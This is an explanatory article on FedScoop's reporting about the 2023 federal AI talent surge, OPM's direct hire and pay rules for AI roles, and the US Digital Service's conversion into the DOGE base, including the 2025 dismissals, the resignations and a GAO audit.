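# FedScoop's coverage of the federal AI talent surge and the US Digital Service

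## FedScoop, the 2023 AI executive order and the US Digital Service

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. One section directed federal agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, and the resulting campaign, the AI talent surge, ran for a little over a year. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That day he also renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology team that had helped with the recruiting, and made it the base of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project he had publicly given to Elon Musk. Mass dismissals followed at the Digital Service and across the government. In December 2025, after the government had shed more than 300,000 jobs in a year, the administration set out to recruit 1,000 technologists through a programme called Tech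 Force, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). FedScoop, a trade news site about technology in the US government, covered the story from the order to the new recruitment drive.

### A trade site and its sources

FedScoop belongs to Scoop News Group, a Washington company that also publishes DefenseScoop, CyberScoop, AIScoop, StateScoop and EdScoop. Its audience is the people who run technology in federal agencies and the companies that sell it to them. On its contact page, FedScoop claims more than 7.1 million "unique engagements" a month, a marketing measure rather than a count of readers. Its reporters in these years included Rebecca Heilweil, Caroline Nihill and Madison Alder, who came from Bloomberg Law and tracks how agencies use AI.

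Scoop News Group sells companies advertising on its news sites as a way to reach their "customers and prospects," and it also runs conferences. The best known, FedTalks, gathers more than 1,000 officials and executives in a Washington hotel. For the November 2026 edition, the calendar site GovEvents, in its *FedTalks* listing, gave a price of $395 for people from industry and free admission for people from government, with the chip and software company Broadcom as a sponsor. According to a FedScoop price list from about 2012, the most expensive sponsorship included a speaking role, a list of attendees with their contact details, and a video of the sponsor's executive on the news site. Those terms may have changed, but officials and vendors still speak at the same conference. The speakers at FedScoop's *FedTalks 2025* included the deputy director of the White House budget office and vice presidents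 of Salesforce and Oracle.

All this gives FedScoop unusually easy access to senior officials. When Scoop News Group launched DefenseScoop, its founder, Goldy Kamali, spoke of "long-standing friendships and relationships" with defence leaders and of events that gave those leaders a platform. A FedScoop job advertisement lists moderating panels among a reporter's duties, so a reporter may host an official at an event and write about that official the same day.

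FedScoop's latest figure for Tech Force comes from Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. On 17 November 2026 he said on stage at FedTalks that "just about 500 engineers" from the programme were at work in agencies. FedScoop published Alder's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) the next day. The figure is a round number from a spoken remark, and Alder cited no document to support it. Kupor was also on the agenda for the group's AITalks conference that year, discussing the AI workforce with FedScoop's executive editor, Billy Mitchell, straight after a vendor's keynote.

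Alder's article makes the shortfall clear. The headline sets the 500 against the original goal of 1,000, and the text puts Kupor's remark that the programme was "going really well" next to the shortfall. The coverage is more likely to be distorted by whose views come first than by a reluctance to criticise. In December 2023, for FedScoop's *AI talent wanted*, Nihill interviewed Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and one of her advisers, Olivia Zhu. Both were delighted with the response to the recruitment campaign. The plainest account of why it might fail came from Lynne Parker, who had already left government.

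### What the order required, and why hiring was hard

Section 10.2 of the order contains the staffing instructions (Federal Register, 2023). Within 45 days, the White House science and budget offices had to identify the missions that most needed AI staff, the kinds of specialist to look for, and faster ways to hire them. By the same deadline, the White House had to convene an AI and Tech Talent Task Force to speed up and track hiring, and to report to the president within 180 days of the order. OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed direct hire authority, which lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants. It then granted that authority for several kinds of AI job. OPM also had 90 days to organise a hiring round in which agencies could recruit together, and 120 days to issue guidance on extra pay.

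The order covered "AI and AI-enabling talent", which includes the data scientists and engineers who build AI systems, as well as product managers, privacy lawyers and technical recruiters.

Section 10.2 sets no target for the number of people to hire. It also provided no money, since the whole order was subject to whatever funds Congress had appropriated. OPM and the task force could meet every deadline above before a single specialist started work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 13 management and talent requirements due by the end of March 2024. GAO concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* that agencies had carried out all 13, but this doesn't show how many AI specialists they had gained.

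Agencies had trouble hiring such people for several reasons, most obviously pay. In *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded that the government cannot match private salaries for technical jobs. Parker made the same point to FedScoop, adding that industry also offers interesting problems and that there are too few trained people.

The hiring process was another obstacle. In ordinary competitive hiring, an agency advertises a post to the public, rates and ranks the applicants, gives eligible veterans preference, and chooses from the top group. This typically takes months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government might bring in AI security experts during a crisis. Jennifer Anastasoff helped found the US Digital Service and later co-founded the Tech Talent Project,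 a nonprofit that promotes government hiring of technologists. She said in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) that people find an interesting post and then either cannot understand the job description or give up because the process is so long.

A less visible problem was that AI had no occupational series of its own, the numbered categories into which the government sorts its posts. The executive order had to reach AI workers through existing series, such as IT specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550) and program analyst (0343), with the words "focused on AI" attached. OPM was also more than a year and a half late in meeting AI staffing requirements set by an earlier law, the AI in Government Act. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, praised OPM's work since the order but warned, in remarks that Stanford Law School reposted, that the surge could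 become a "talent blip" without a forecast of needs and an occupational series. Without a job code for AI specialists, any count of the hires also depends on how each agency decides who is one.

It is debatable which of these obstacles mattered most. Parker stressed the shortage of experts. Anastasoff had heard for a decade that technologists do not want government jobs, and said flatly that they do. The task force's early figures support Anastasoff's view, at least on interest. Applications for AI and AI-enabling roles from January to March 2024 were double those of similar periods in the two previous years. But applying takes little effort, and the increase does not show how many applicants could do the work or would have accepted the salary.

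The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order, mainly because of its demands on AI developers. Anastasoff told Government Executive that losing the hiring section would hurt because a president's backing helps agencies act. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025 through another titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. He also told the budget office to revise two memos that came from it, FedScoop reported in *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work*. One of them, M-24-10, contained the official definition of AI and AI-enabling roles. The repeal ended the instruction to recruit but did not by itself dismiss anyone agencies had already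 hired.

### The US Digital Service before 2025

The US Digital Service grew out of the effort to fix HealthCare.gov, the site where Americans were to buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The site barely worked when the government opened it in 2013, and engineers from the private sector helped fix it. In August 2014 President Barack Obama set up a permanent team to do the same for other broken systems. Its first head, Mikey Dickerson, left Google for the job. The team was part of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and sent its people to work within agencies.

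Its later projects included the tax agency's free online filing pilot, a tool for tracking passport renewals, and the site that directed people to COVID-19 vaccines. Few members of the public would have known about the office's role. A former employee told Scripps News for *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service* that the office deliberately let agencies take the credit, and some staff came to regret this once the office needed defenders.

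Mina Hsiang, an engineer who had worked on the HealthCare.gov rescue, became the US Digital Service's third administrator in 2021. FedScoop reported the appointment in Mitchell's *Mina Hsiang appointed USDS administrator*. The article's photograph showed Hsiang speaking in 2015 at a conference that FedScoop had presented for a database company. Mitchell noted that the office had kept a lower profile in recent years. The office had just received $200 million from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, which was several times its total funding since 2014.

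Technologists joined for tours of duty, usually taking a large pay cut. They held term appointments, which are federal jobs with a fixed end date, usually no more than four years away. Pat Tamburrino, a former personnel chief at the Defense Department, argued in Government Executive that hiring is simpler when the offer is two or three years of public service rather than forty. The drawback is that such an office must keep recruiting to stay the same size, and an administration can shrink it simply by letting the terms run out.

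New federal employees are also vulnerable because they first serve a probationary period, usually a year or two, during which they have few rights to appeal if managers dismiss them. Many of the specialists who joined agencies during 2024 were probably still on probation, or on a fixed term, when the administration changed.

The Digital Service had to recruit for itself and help other agencies recruit. The executive order gave it and other bodies 45 days to draw up recruitment plans. Hsiang welcomed the attention to talent, telling a Washington conference in February 2024 that the order was "a statement of purpose" as well as a tool, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Her staff helped the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI specialists and prepared a four-month course for government recruiters. They also worked on AI themselves. At the Social Security Administration they used it to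 sort call-centre data and find out what was keeping callers waiting, Axios reported in June 2024, and at the Department of Homeland Security they worked on AI pilots, including one for disaster planning.

The US Digital Service's own recruiting had the wider problem on a smaller scale. By April 2024 the surge had brought it 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with AI or AI-enabling expertise, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. It had hired 23 technologists. The task force counted one AI or AI-enabling hire there up to the end of March, with seven more planned by the end of August. The Digital Service sought senior people and could be selective, so a low acceptance rate is not a failing in itself. But a lack of interest cannot explain why it made only one AI or AI-enabling hire in five months when 507 applicants had relevant expertise.

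Sources give different figures for the size of the US Digital Service before the takeover. The task force put it at over 200 in April 2024, including support staff. Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where Hsiang took a fellowship after leaving, gives a figure of over 200 technologists in *Mina Hsiang, former Administrator of the United States Digital Service*. Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025) also gives a headcount of "200-plus" in late 2024. But employees who spoke to Scripps News said the office had more than 160 people when Trump took office. People may have left in between, or the sources may have counted different groups. The choice of figure affects any estimate of how many staff were lost in the takeover, because starting from 160 leaves out a fifth of a 200-person office.

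Conflicts of this sort are common in the record because of the kinds of evidence it contains. Official documents (the orders, OPM's memos and the task force's plans) are exact about what agencies had to do or could do, but they seldom show whether anyone did it. Staff accounts of events inside the Digital Service after January 2025 come from few people, mostly anonymous ones who had lost their jobs or resigned. Scripps News, for example, spoke to seven current and former employees. Government figures are the only evidence on the scale of the hiring, but they use a category loose enough to include a recruiter, and the agencies that supplied them were reporting on their own performance.

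## Official documents: how agencies were to recruit AI specialists

The earliest document agencies had to work from was a list of the skills that AI work requires. OPM published it on 6 July 2023, before the order, under the AI in Government Act of 2020. OPM later used the list to decide which jobs counted as AI, though the list itself opened no posts and changed no hiring rules. A program analyst, for instance, comes under direct hire authority for AI only if the work involves designing and developing AI systems and calls for skills on the list, according to *Direct Hire Authority*, OPM's guide for personnel offices. An analyst who only writes policy about AI would not qualify, although the order's phrase "AI and AI-enabling talent" was broad enough to include one.

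### AI.gov, job fairs and pooled hiring

For applicants, the campaign began at AI.gov, which Fortune (2024) found was mainly a recruiting page. FedScoop described a government "searching far and wide" for people, a phrase Fortune quoted in its article about the site. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force called the application page a "single front door" for AI professionals.

An archived copy of the page *Join the National AI Talent Surge* lists seven routes for professionals: USAJOBS (the government's general job site), the Defense Department's digital and AI office, the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, the US Digital Service, and three fellowship programmes. All three fellowships had closed for the year by the time the copy was saved. The page gathered the programmes in one place, but people still had to apply to each one separately.

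According to the task force, participating technology programmes received on average 288% more AI applications in the month after the order than in earlier periods, and some reported increases of 600% to 2,000%. Increases that large are easier to reach from a small base. For example, a programme that had received five AI applications would need only about 100 to report a 2,000% increase.

OPM also set up a working group called Tech to Gov, which brought together personnel specialists, recruiters and hiring managers. It held an online job fair for AI and AI-enabling roles with a coalition of nonprofits in April 2024. More than 1,700 people from all 50 states registered, according to OPM (2024). By July, nearly 4,700 people had attended at least one of the coalition's four fairs, Government Executive (2024) reported. Job seekers could apply on the spot, and some recruiters made tentative offers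 the same day.

Pooled hiring was meant to avoid repeated work. Several agencies share one job announcement and one assessment. Applicants who pass go on a list, called a shared certificate, from which any of those agencies can hire. An applicant who narrowly misses a post at one agency can then get a similar one at another without reapplying.

### Direct hire authority and Schedule A appointments

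On 29 December 2023 OPM gave agencies two faster ways to hire, which Alder covered for FedScoop in *OPM authorizes direct hire authority, excepted service appointments*. She listed the four occupations that direct hire authority would cover (IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts) and noted that Schedule A appointments were not for technical AI jobs. She did not give the grades or the end date.

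Both are in the 2023 memo by Kiran Ahuja, then OPM's director, *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The authority runs until 31 December 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. It covers grades GS-9 to GS-15 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which has 15 grades. Biden had told OPM to review the need at every grade, but the most junior posts stayed under the ordinary rules. OPM's list goes up to GS-15, but Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* mistakenly put the top grade at GS-13, which would exclude the two grades where an agency would place its most senior specialists.

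An agency using the authority confirms that the post involves AI and is in a listed occupation and grade, then advertises it on USAJOBS. Federal employees who have lost their jobs and hold priority rights still come first. Staff use an assessment suited to the job to check whether each applicant meets the qualifications.

The waivers apply from this point, so the agency does not score qualified applicants against one another, veterans get no preference, and the manager need not choose from the highest-ranked names. Ahuja told agencies to assess applications in the order they arrived and select qualified people in roughly the same order. A background investigation follows, and the new employee normally serves a year of probation.

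Selecting by order of arrival is an odd way to recruit experts, because the agency hires the first person who is good enough, even if a much better one applies a week later. The agency can reduce this risk by setting a high standard, but then it needs a demanding test and someone able to judge the answers, whom an agency short of AI specialists may not have.

Ahuja also required quarterly reports on each position filled this way, with the numbers of announcements, qualified applicants, selections and hires. Those reports would show whether the authority brought anyone in.

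Under Schedule A, unlike direct hire authority, an agency did not have to advertise the post publicly but did have to apply veterans' preference. The jobs were temporary and supported the order, such as measuring an agency's AI capacity, studying its workforce or bringing new technical staff on board. An appointment could last a year, and the agency could extend it for one more. These employees might qualify for health insurance but not for a federal pension. An agency could, for example, use Schedule A to hire a recruiter, who would then use direct hire authority to find an engineer.

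### A data scientist's application under both sets of rules

The four occupations in the December memo did not include data scientists. As Alder noted, OPM had given agencies direct hire authority for data scientists three months earlier. Ahuja's memo gives the grades as GS-11 to GS-15. The law waives the same steps in both cases.

Suppose that in spring 2024 an agency advertises one GS-13 data scientist post for two weeks. Eighty people apply, and 20 are qualified. One of the 20, who is not a veteran, applies on the second day.

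Under the ordinary rules, personnel staff wait until the announcement closes, check all 80 applications and rate the 20 qualified applicants, usually by sorting them into quality groups. Within each group, veterans with preference go ahead of everyone else. The manager receives the names in the top group and will probably never see those in the second. To hire a top-group applicant without preference ahead of a veteran who has it, the agency must go through a formal procedure to pass over the veteran.

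Under direct hire authority, staff can assess the application on the third day. If the applicant qualifies, the manager can make an offer without waiting for most of the other 79 applications to arrive. A veteran who applies on the tenth day has no right to be considered first. The agency saves the time spent waiting and ranking, but direct hire authority doesn't change the salary, the background investigation, or the job description that the applicant had to make sense of before applying.

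Data scientists come under a separate authority, so agencies record their appointments under a different code. A count of hires under the AI authority would therefore miss data scientists hired directly, even those who build AI systems full time.

### Guidance on skills and pay

OPM released the competency model and the guidance on skills-based hiring on 29 April 2024. It gave FedScoop a statement before the release, and FedScoop's *OPM issues generative AI guidance, competency model for AI roles* presented the documents as a better roadmap for agencies filling AI jobs. A competency model lists the skills a job requires, so agencies can test for them instead of relying on degrees or previous job titles. OPM had asked federal employees and supervisors who worked with AI to rate the skills and tasks in their jobs, and it used the answers to check its July 2023 list.

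This was a sensible reform for a field in which many capable people have unusual careers. But it required more work from agencies than direct hire authority did, because someone had to design and run the tests. OPM planned to judge its success by how many job postings used such assessments, how often managers selected someone, and how satisfied managers were.

Job titles were easier to fix, because agencies could change them without waiting for new guidance from OPM. In GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, Michael Boyce, who directed the AI Corps at Homeland Security, said agencies should stop advertising for an "IT specialist", a title many AI experts do not recognise. His team's latest advertisement was for an "artificial intelligence technology expert".

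The pay guidance came two months before the competency model. OPM shared it with FedScoop, and FedScoop's *OPM outlines incentives to attract, retain federal AI workforce* accurately described the main terms. For a hard-to-fill post, an agency could offer a recruit up to 25% of basic pay for each year the recruit agreed to stay, for at most four years. On a salary of $120,000, that is up to $30,000 for each year, or $120,000 for four years. If OPM had approved direct hire authority for a job, the agency needed no other evidence that the post was hard to fill.

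Ahuja (2024), in *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*, listed other options. Agencies could repay up to $10,000 of an employee's student loans a year, up to a total of $60,000, or start a recruit on a higher step of the pay grade. With OPM's approval, they could pay up to a cabinet secretary's rate for a post that needed extremely rare expertise.

These incentives were not new. The order had called only for guidance on existing pay rules, and Ahuja pointed out that agencies could use the same incentives for any job they struggled to fill. An AI team therefore had to compete for bonus money with every other office in its agency that was struggling to hire. The guidance was most useful to managers who had the money but did not know they could spend it this way.

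### Thirteen completed requirements and a missing forecast

At the 180-day mark, at the end of April 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task on schedule, MeriTalk reported. In its September review, GAO found all 13 requirements completed, which gave the claim some independent support.

GAO chose those 13 requirements from more than 100 in the order, partly because each affected the whole government and had a clear deliverable. Requiring a clear deliverable favours tasks that end in a document or a meeting. Seven of the 13 concerned talent, and four of those were OPM's tasks on hiring rules, Schedule A appointments, pooled hiring and pay. The other six included setting up two councils and publishing a framework for approving cloud services. GAO read the agencies' documents, interviewed officials, and marked a requirement as fully implemented when the evidence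 satisfied its wording, so OPM could meet the Schedule A requirement just by considering such appointments.

Daniel Ho's warning of a "talent blip", in remarks reposted by Stanford Law School, was about a different set of duties. The AI in Government Act required OPM to estimate how many AI positions the government had, forecast how many it would need, and create or update an occupational series for them. Ho called the delays "puzzling" and took them as a sign of "big structural challenges in federal hiring." Without these figures, the government cannot tell whether a year of recruiting has closed the gap, or notice quickly when AI specialists start to leave.

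Ho's and GAO's findings are consistent. GAO found that OPM had completed all its tasks under the order, but an earlier GAO report had found OPM's legal duty to update the occupational series "partially unimplemented", according to Government Executive.

In its study, OPM found people doing AI work in many occupations and concluded that a single series would not suit agencies' varied needs, so it did not create one. This is a fair point, since an economist who builds forecasting models is still an economist. But it answers only one of Ho's two complaints, because OPM could leave AI staff in their existing occupations and still count them. In April 2024 OPM issued guidance on classifying AI posts within existing occupations, which also covered qualifications and assessment. FedScoop correctly reported that the guidance came from the 2020 law and not from Biden's order. OPM's spokesperson did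 not mention a forecast.

### What remained after the repeal

Brookings noted that Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 did not address what agencies had already done under it. Direct hire authority survived. It rests on a section of the federal civil service law that lets OPM waive the ranking rules when it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and OPM never withdrew that finding for AI. Hinton's *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) reminded agencies that they could still use both the authority and the pay incentives. In August 2026 OPM's website still listed the authority, with the same 2028 end date and a reference to the revoked order.

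The memo set the same end date for Schedule A appointments, but it limited them to people carrying out Biden's order. That order is no longer in effect, so it is hard to see what work a new appointee could lawfully do under the Schedule A authority.

The Trump administration relaunched AI.gov in July 2025 to present its plan for "global dominance" in AI, along with a Presidential AI Challenge for young people, according to TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’* (2025). Civic Tech Field Guide's *National AI Talent Surge*, a directory entry last edited in June 2026, marks the old recruiting page as inactive.

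The new administration still wanted AI staff. In April 2025 the budget director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its workforce passage "strongly encouraged" agencies to prioritize recruiting, developing and keeping technical staff for AI roles. Brian Bennett reported in Time that the administration had "directed" every agency to find and hire such people, which is stronger than the passage's wording.

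OPM's guidance for the 2027 budget year, dated 30 July 2026, is more demanding. Nextgov/FCW covered it in August in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). In *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026), Kupor told agencies to set aside posts and payroll money for technology staff, including AI specialists, and to submit their plans by 30 September. He set a government-wide target of filling at least 60% of outside selections for competitive posts from shared certificates, and said at least a third of all outside hires should be early in their careers. Every outside hire must pass a proper assessment, even under direct hire authority, and applicants' self-ratings are not enough. The assessment rule addresses the main weakness of hiring in order of arrival, provided the tests are good.

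Kupor also asked for a forecast of technology hires for each quarter. That provides some of what Ho wanted, but the category combines AI with cybersecurity, software and other technical work, so an agency could meet the requirement without working out how many AI specialists it needs.

Under an executive order of October 2025, a committee of senior officials in each agency must approve new posts and hiring, a step that did not exist during the surge. Direct hire authority shortens the process once a vacancy is open, but the committee must still approve the vacancy.

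Many of the methods are familiar. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, noted that the Biden administration had also used shared job postings, student job sites and technology recruiting programmes. Skills-based hiring has also continued, and a 60-page OPM guide from April 2026 gives more weight to technical ability and less to reading comprehension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires* (2026). In mid-2026 OPM counted 3,529 candidates on its shared lists who had passed the assessments and whom agencies could hire immediately, 1,829 of them in technology.

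## Staff accounts, dismissal notices and an audit: the Digital Service becomes the base of DOGE

In FedScoop's *Trump rescinds Biden AI order, creates DOGE, orders in-person work* (2025), Alder led with the repeal and turned to the US Digital Service several paragraphs later. She correctly reported that the office had a new name and the task of modernising government software, and that it now contained a separate temporary body to carry out the president's "18-month DOGE agenda". Much of the later confusion about whether DOGE still existed came from treating the office and the temporary body as one.

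### Executive Order 14158

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency”* (2025), renamed the Digital Service the United States DOGE Service and established it in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for him. The Digital Service was already in the Executive Office, as part of the budget office. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), the order made it a free-standing unit whose administrator reports to the White House chief of staff.

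The same administrator was to head the DOGE temporary organization, which Trump created under a law that allows both volunteers and paid staff. He set the organization to close on 4 July 2026, without ending any other part of the order.

Each agency head had 30 days to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. The teams belonged to their agencies, but the administrator had a say in choosing them. Members could be special government employees, who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep outside jobs. Agency heads also had to give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

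The order doesn't mention dismissing staff or cancelling contracts; that work came from other orders. A hiring freeze gave the administrator a role in planning a smaller workforce, and in February Trump told agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs and to consult their DOGE team leads about new hiring.

### Why an existing office was useful

Trump gave no reason in the order for building on the Digital Service, so every explanation is an inference. The best-supported one is that it let DOGE start with staff, flexible hiring powers and a place in the White House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025), the office had about 220 people in 2024, most of them appointed outside competitive hiring, and Congress already funded it through an account for information technology.

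In Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Service employees are being re-interviewed under DOGE transition* (2025), Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a civil service nonprofit, pointed to the volunteers. She said that she had never seen the temporary-organization law used before and that it would let DOGE bring in people with a broad mandate. GAO later identified only three volunteers, so the advantage of using volunteers was probably smaller than it looked in January 2025.

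Access to records was another attraction. Roll Call's *‘DOGE’ formally established under White House* (2025) suggested that this access could help DOGE officials look for savings, a use the order doesn't mention.

Critics suspected that the aim was secrecy. The law generally requires public reports and meetings when outsiders advise the government as a committee, and in November 2024 Trump had announced that DOGE would provide advice "from outside of Government". Bill Shackelford, who led an association of federal employees and retirees, feared that the Digital Service was a "trojan horse" for avoiding those rules. Moving DOGE inside the government weakened the case for applying them, but that does not prove Trump moved it to avoid them.

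Not everyone connected with the old office objected. Dickerson, its first head, was surprised by how closely the order matched his "wish list" from 2014. Hsiang, its most recent head, thought some link with DOGE made sense, but not housing all of DOGE's staff there.

### From re-interviews to resignations

Within days, DOGE was re-interviewing the existing staff. Nextgov/FCW, citing two former members of the office and internal messages, reported that interviewers asked what people were working on, whether they would move to Washington and why the office wasn't delivering, and set technical assessments. Nobody had re-interviewed the staff when Trump first took office or when Biden did, though new managers might reasonably ask such questions. One source said employees feared a loyalty test.

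The 21 people who resigned on 25 February went further in a joint letter, which the Associated Press reported in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025). They wrote that interviewers with White House visitor badges had asked about political loyalty, that some of the interviewers would not give their names, and that several showed little technical ability. The letter is first-hand testimony from a large share of the remaining staff, but they wrote it to explain why they were leaving. The January report independently supports their claims that the interviews took place and that staff feared a loyalty test, but not that interviewers asked about loyalty.

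A dismissed designer told Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*, that staff also heard at a meeting that "the agency you joined no longer exists". Another employee told Goldman about a session with Stephanie Holmes, who introduced herself as DOGE's personnel representative. When asked about future recruiting, Holmes urged people to accept the government-wide offer to resign in return for pay through September.

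The dismissals came on Friday 14 February, in an unsigned email that Nextgov/FCW viewed. It cited "restructuring and changes" to the office's mission and told the recipient that the office "no longer has a need for your services."

The White House did not answer when Nextgov/FCW asked how many people had lost their jobs. One dismissed employee publicly estimated about 50, while another knew of 29, which is best read as a minimum. A source for Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) put the number at 30 to 50. Slodysko and Tau reported about 40 dismissals and about 65 people remaining, which fits the dismissed designer's recollection that a third of the staff went. But those figures total only about 105, roughly half the more than 200 staff Nextgov/FCW reported for late 2024. Either many people had left without being dismissed, some perhaps through the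 resignation offer, or the sources counted different groups.

Only one of the 40 was an engineer, according to Slodysko and Tau. Most of the others worked in design, product management, personnel or contracting. The engineer, Jonathan Kamens, believed he lost his job for endorsing Kamala Harris on his blog and criticising Musk in chats with colleagues. That is plausible, since DOGE kept the other engineers, but it is his inference. The pattern among the rest suggests that DOGE chose whom to dismiss more by type of job than by politics.

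About a third of the remaining staff resigned, and this time those leaving included engineers and data scientists. In their letter, they said they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, endanger Americans' data or dismantle public services. Some gave their reasons under their own names. Anne Marshall, who directed data science and engineering and had spent 13 years at Amazon, wrote that she did not believe DOGE could continue the office's work. Itir Cole, who had worked on software for tracking deadly diseases, wrote that nearly all of her team had been fired and locked out of their computers with no time to hand over their work.

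### The administration's answer

The administration presented the change as keeping an election promise. After the dismissals, Harrison Fields, a White House spokesman, said Trump had a mandate to root out waste, fraud and abuse, and that the task was overdue. Musk argued that interest on the national debt already exceeded the Defense Department's spending. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, responded to the resignations by saying that protests and lawsuits would not deter the president. Katie Miller, whom Trump had named to DOGE, described those who left as remote workers who hung "Trans flags" from their workplaces.

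Fields responded to the resignations by telling Nextgov/FCW that "leftover career bureaucrats who don't align with the President or DOGE" were not welcome. He was wrong to call them career bureaucrats, since most had come from private companies to serve terms of a few years. But the White House had now said on the record that alignment with the president mattered, which supports the staff's account of the interviews better than another anonymous source would.

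The White House was less open about who ran the office, and on 25 February Leavitt refused to name the administrator from the podium. The administration then identified Amy Gleason, a health technology executive who had previously worked at the Digital Service, as acting administrator. Leavitt said Gleason had held the post for weeks, but in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), three people with knowledge of the office said staff had not understood her role that way.

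Gleason became acting administrator on 18 February, four days after the dismissals, according to sworn evidence collected by GAO. A US DOGE Service official testified that before then Steve Davis, a longtime Musk deputy, had authority over hiring for the temporary organization. The official said only the acting administrator had authority over other employees. Vought, the budget director, gave a different account in June, when he told Congress that Davis had led the office.

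### How FedScoop reported the wider dismissals

FedScoop's February 2025 report on firings at OPM itself relied on unnamed sources, a call and a dismissal notice that its reporters viewed. A genuine notice is good evidence of what the agency told an employee and when, but not of how many others received one or whether the stated reason was the real one. Someone on a call can report what managers said but may not know who made the decision. Several sources also provide less evidence than they seem to if they all heard the news on the same call.

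The same limits apply to FedScoop's reporting that month on the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and runs shared technology services. FedScoop (2025) reported, based on a source and documents it was shown, that a calendar invitation to a session with DOGE representatives showed no government email address for them. Only one source said that 55 of the 70 people in the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, faced termination. That figure does not establish how many eventually left.

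The source also said Thomas Shedd, who ran the GSA's technology arm, had kept communication with staff to a minimum. A GSA spokesperson disputed this and pointed to several all-hands meetings, and FedScoop added the response to the article. Both accounts could be true, since a manager can hold large meetings and still tell staff little.

### The office starts hiring again

By summer 2025 the US DOGE Service was trying to replace the people it had lost. In *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring*, two sources told Nextgov/FCW that the service wanted to fill 40 posts on its permanent side. Internal emails asked staff to refer designers, product managers and engineers, two of the groups most affected by the February cuts. A government employee said agencies with unfinished Digital Service projects had struggled to find people to complete them.

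The hiring continued into 2026, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government*. In April, Chase Ausley, one of the office's three directors, gave FedScoop a newer headcount at the AITalks conference. The last line of this table comes from FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026).

| Date | Staff | Where the figure comes from |
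|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 230 | The Digital Service's own report, cited by GAO |
| February 2025, after the dismissals | About 65 | Slodysko and Tau |
| July 2025 | About 25 | One unnamed source, in Nextgov/FCW |
| January 2026 | About 70 | A LinkedIn post, cited by Nextgov/FCW |
| April 2026 | About 90 | Ausley's estimate, to FedScoop |

The evidence that staffing fell is stronger than the evidence for any single figure. The evidence for the recovery is a LinkedIn post and an estimate an official gave during a recruiting drive, and Ausley declined to give organisational details. Even if both numbers are right, the office had regained less than half of its 2024 strength, mostly with new people. A former engineer there told Nextgov/FCW that it might still be working on Digital Service projects, "but this is a different organization."

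### GAO's count and the missing records

GAO searched court filings, public statements and agency records to find out who had worked for DOGE. It identified 206 "DOGE personnel" who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026.

GAO counted every employee of the US DOGE Service during that period, so its total is not the size of Musk's team. A designer who joined the Digital Service in 2023 and lost her job on 14 February 2025 would count as DOGE personnel. The largest group, 127 people, held the title of digital services expert or consultant and worked in areas such as design and engineering. Many of them had probably worked at the Digital Service before the takeover, though GAO did not separate old staff from new.

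GAO also excluded from the total members of agency DOGE teams who never held a White House position, although they did much of DOGE's work, and it missed anyone whose name did not appear in the filings or the agencies' replies.

Ten of the 25 agencies that GAO asked had not supplied the information by its cutoff of 23 July 2026. They included the State Department, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, and the Agency for International Development, which DOGE had helped to dismantle. Homeland Security sent its documents a day late. The Executive Office of the President answered some questions but withheld personnel and training records and did not respond to requests for interviews. GAO could not tell which White House office had employed 33 of the 206.

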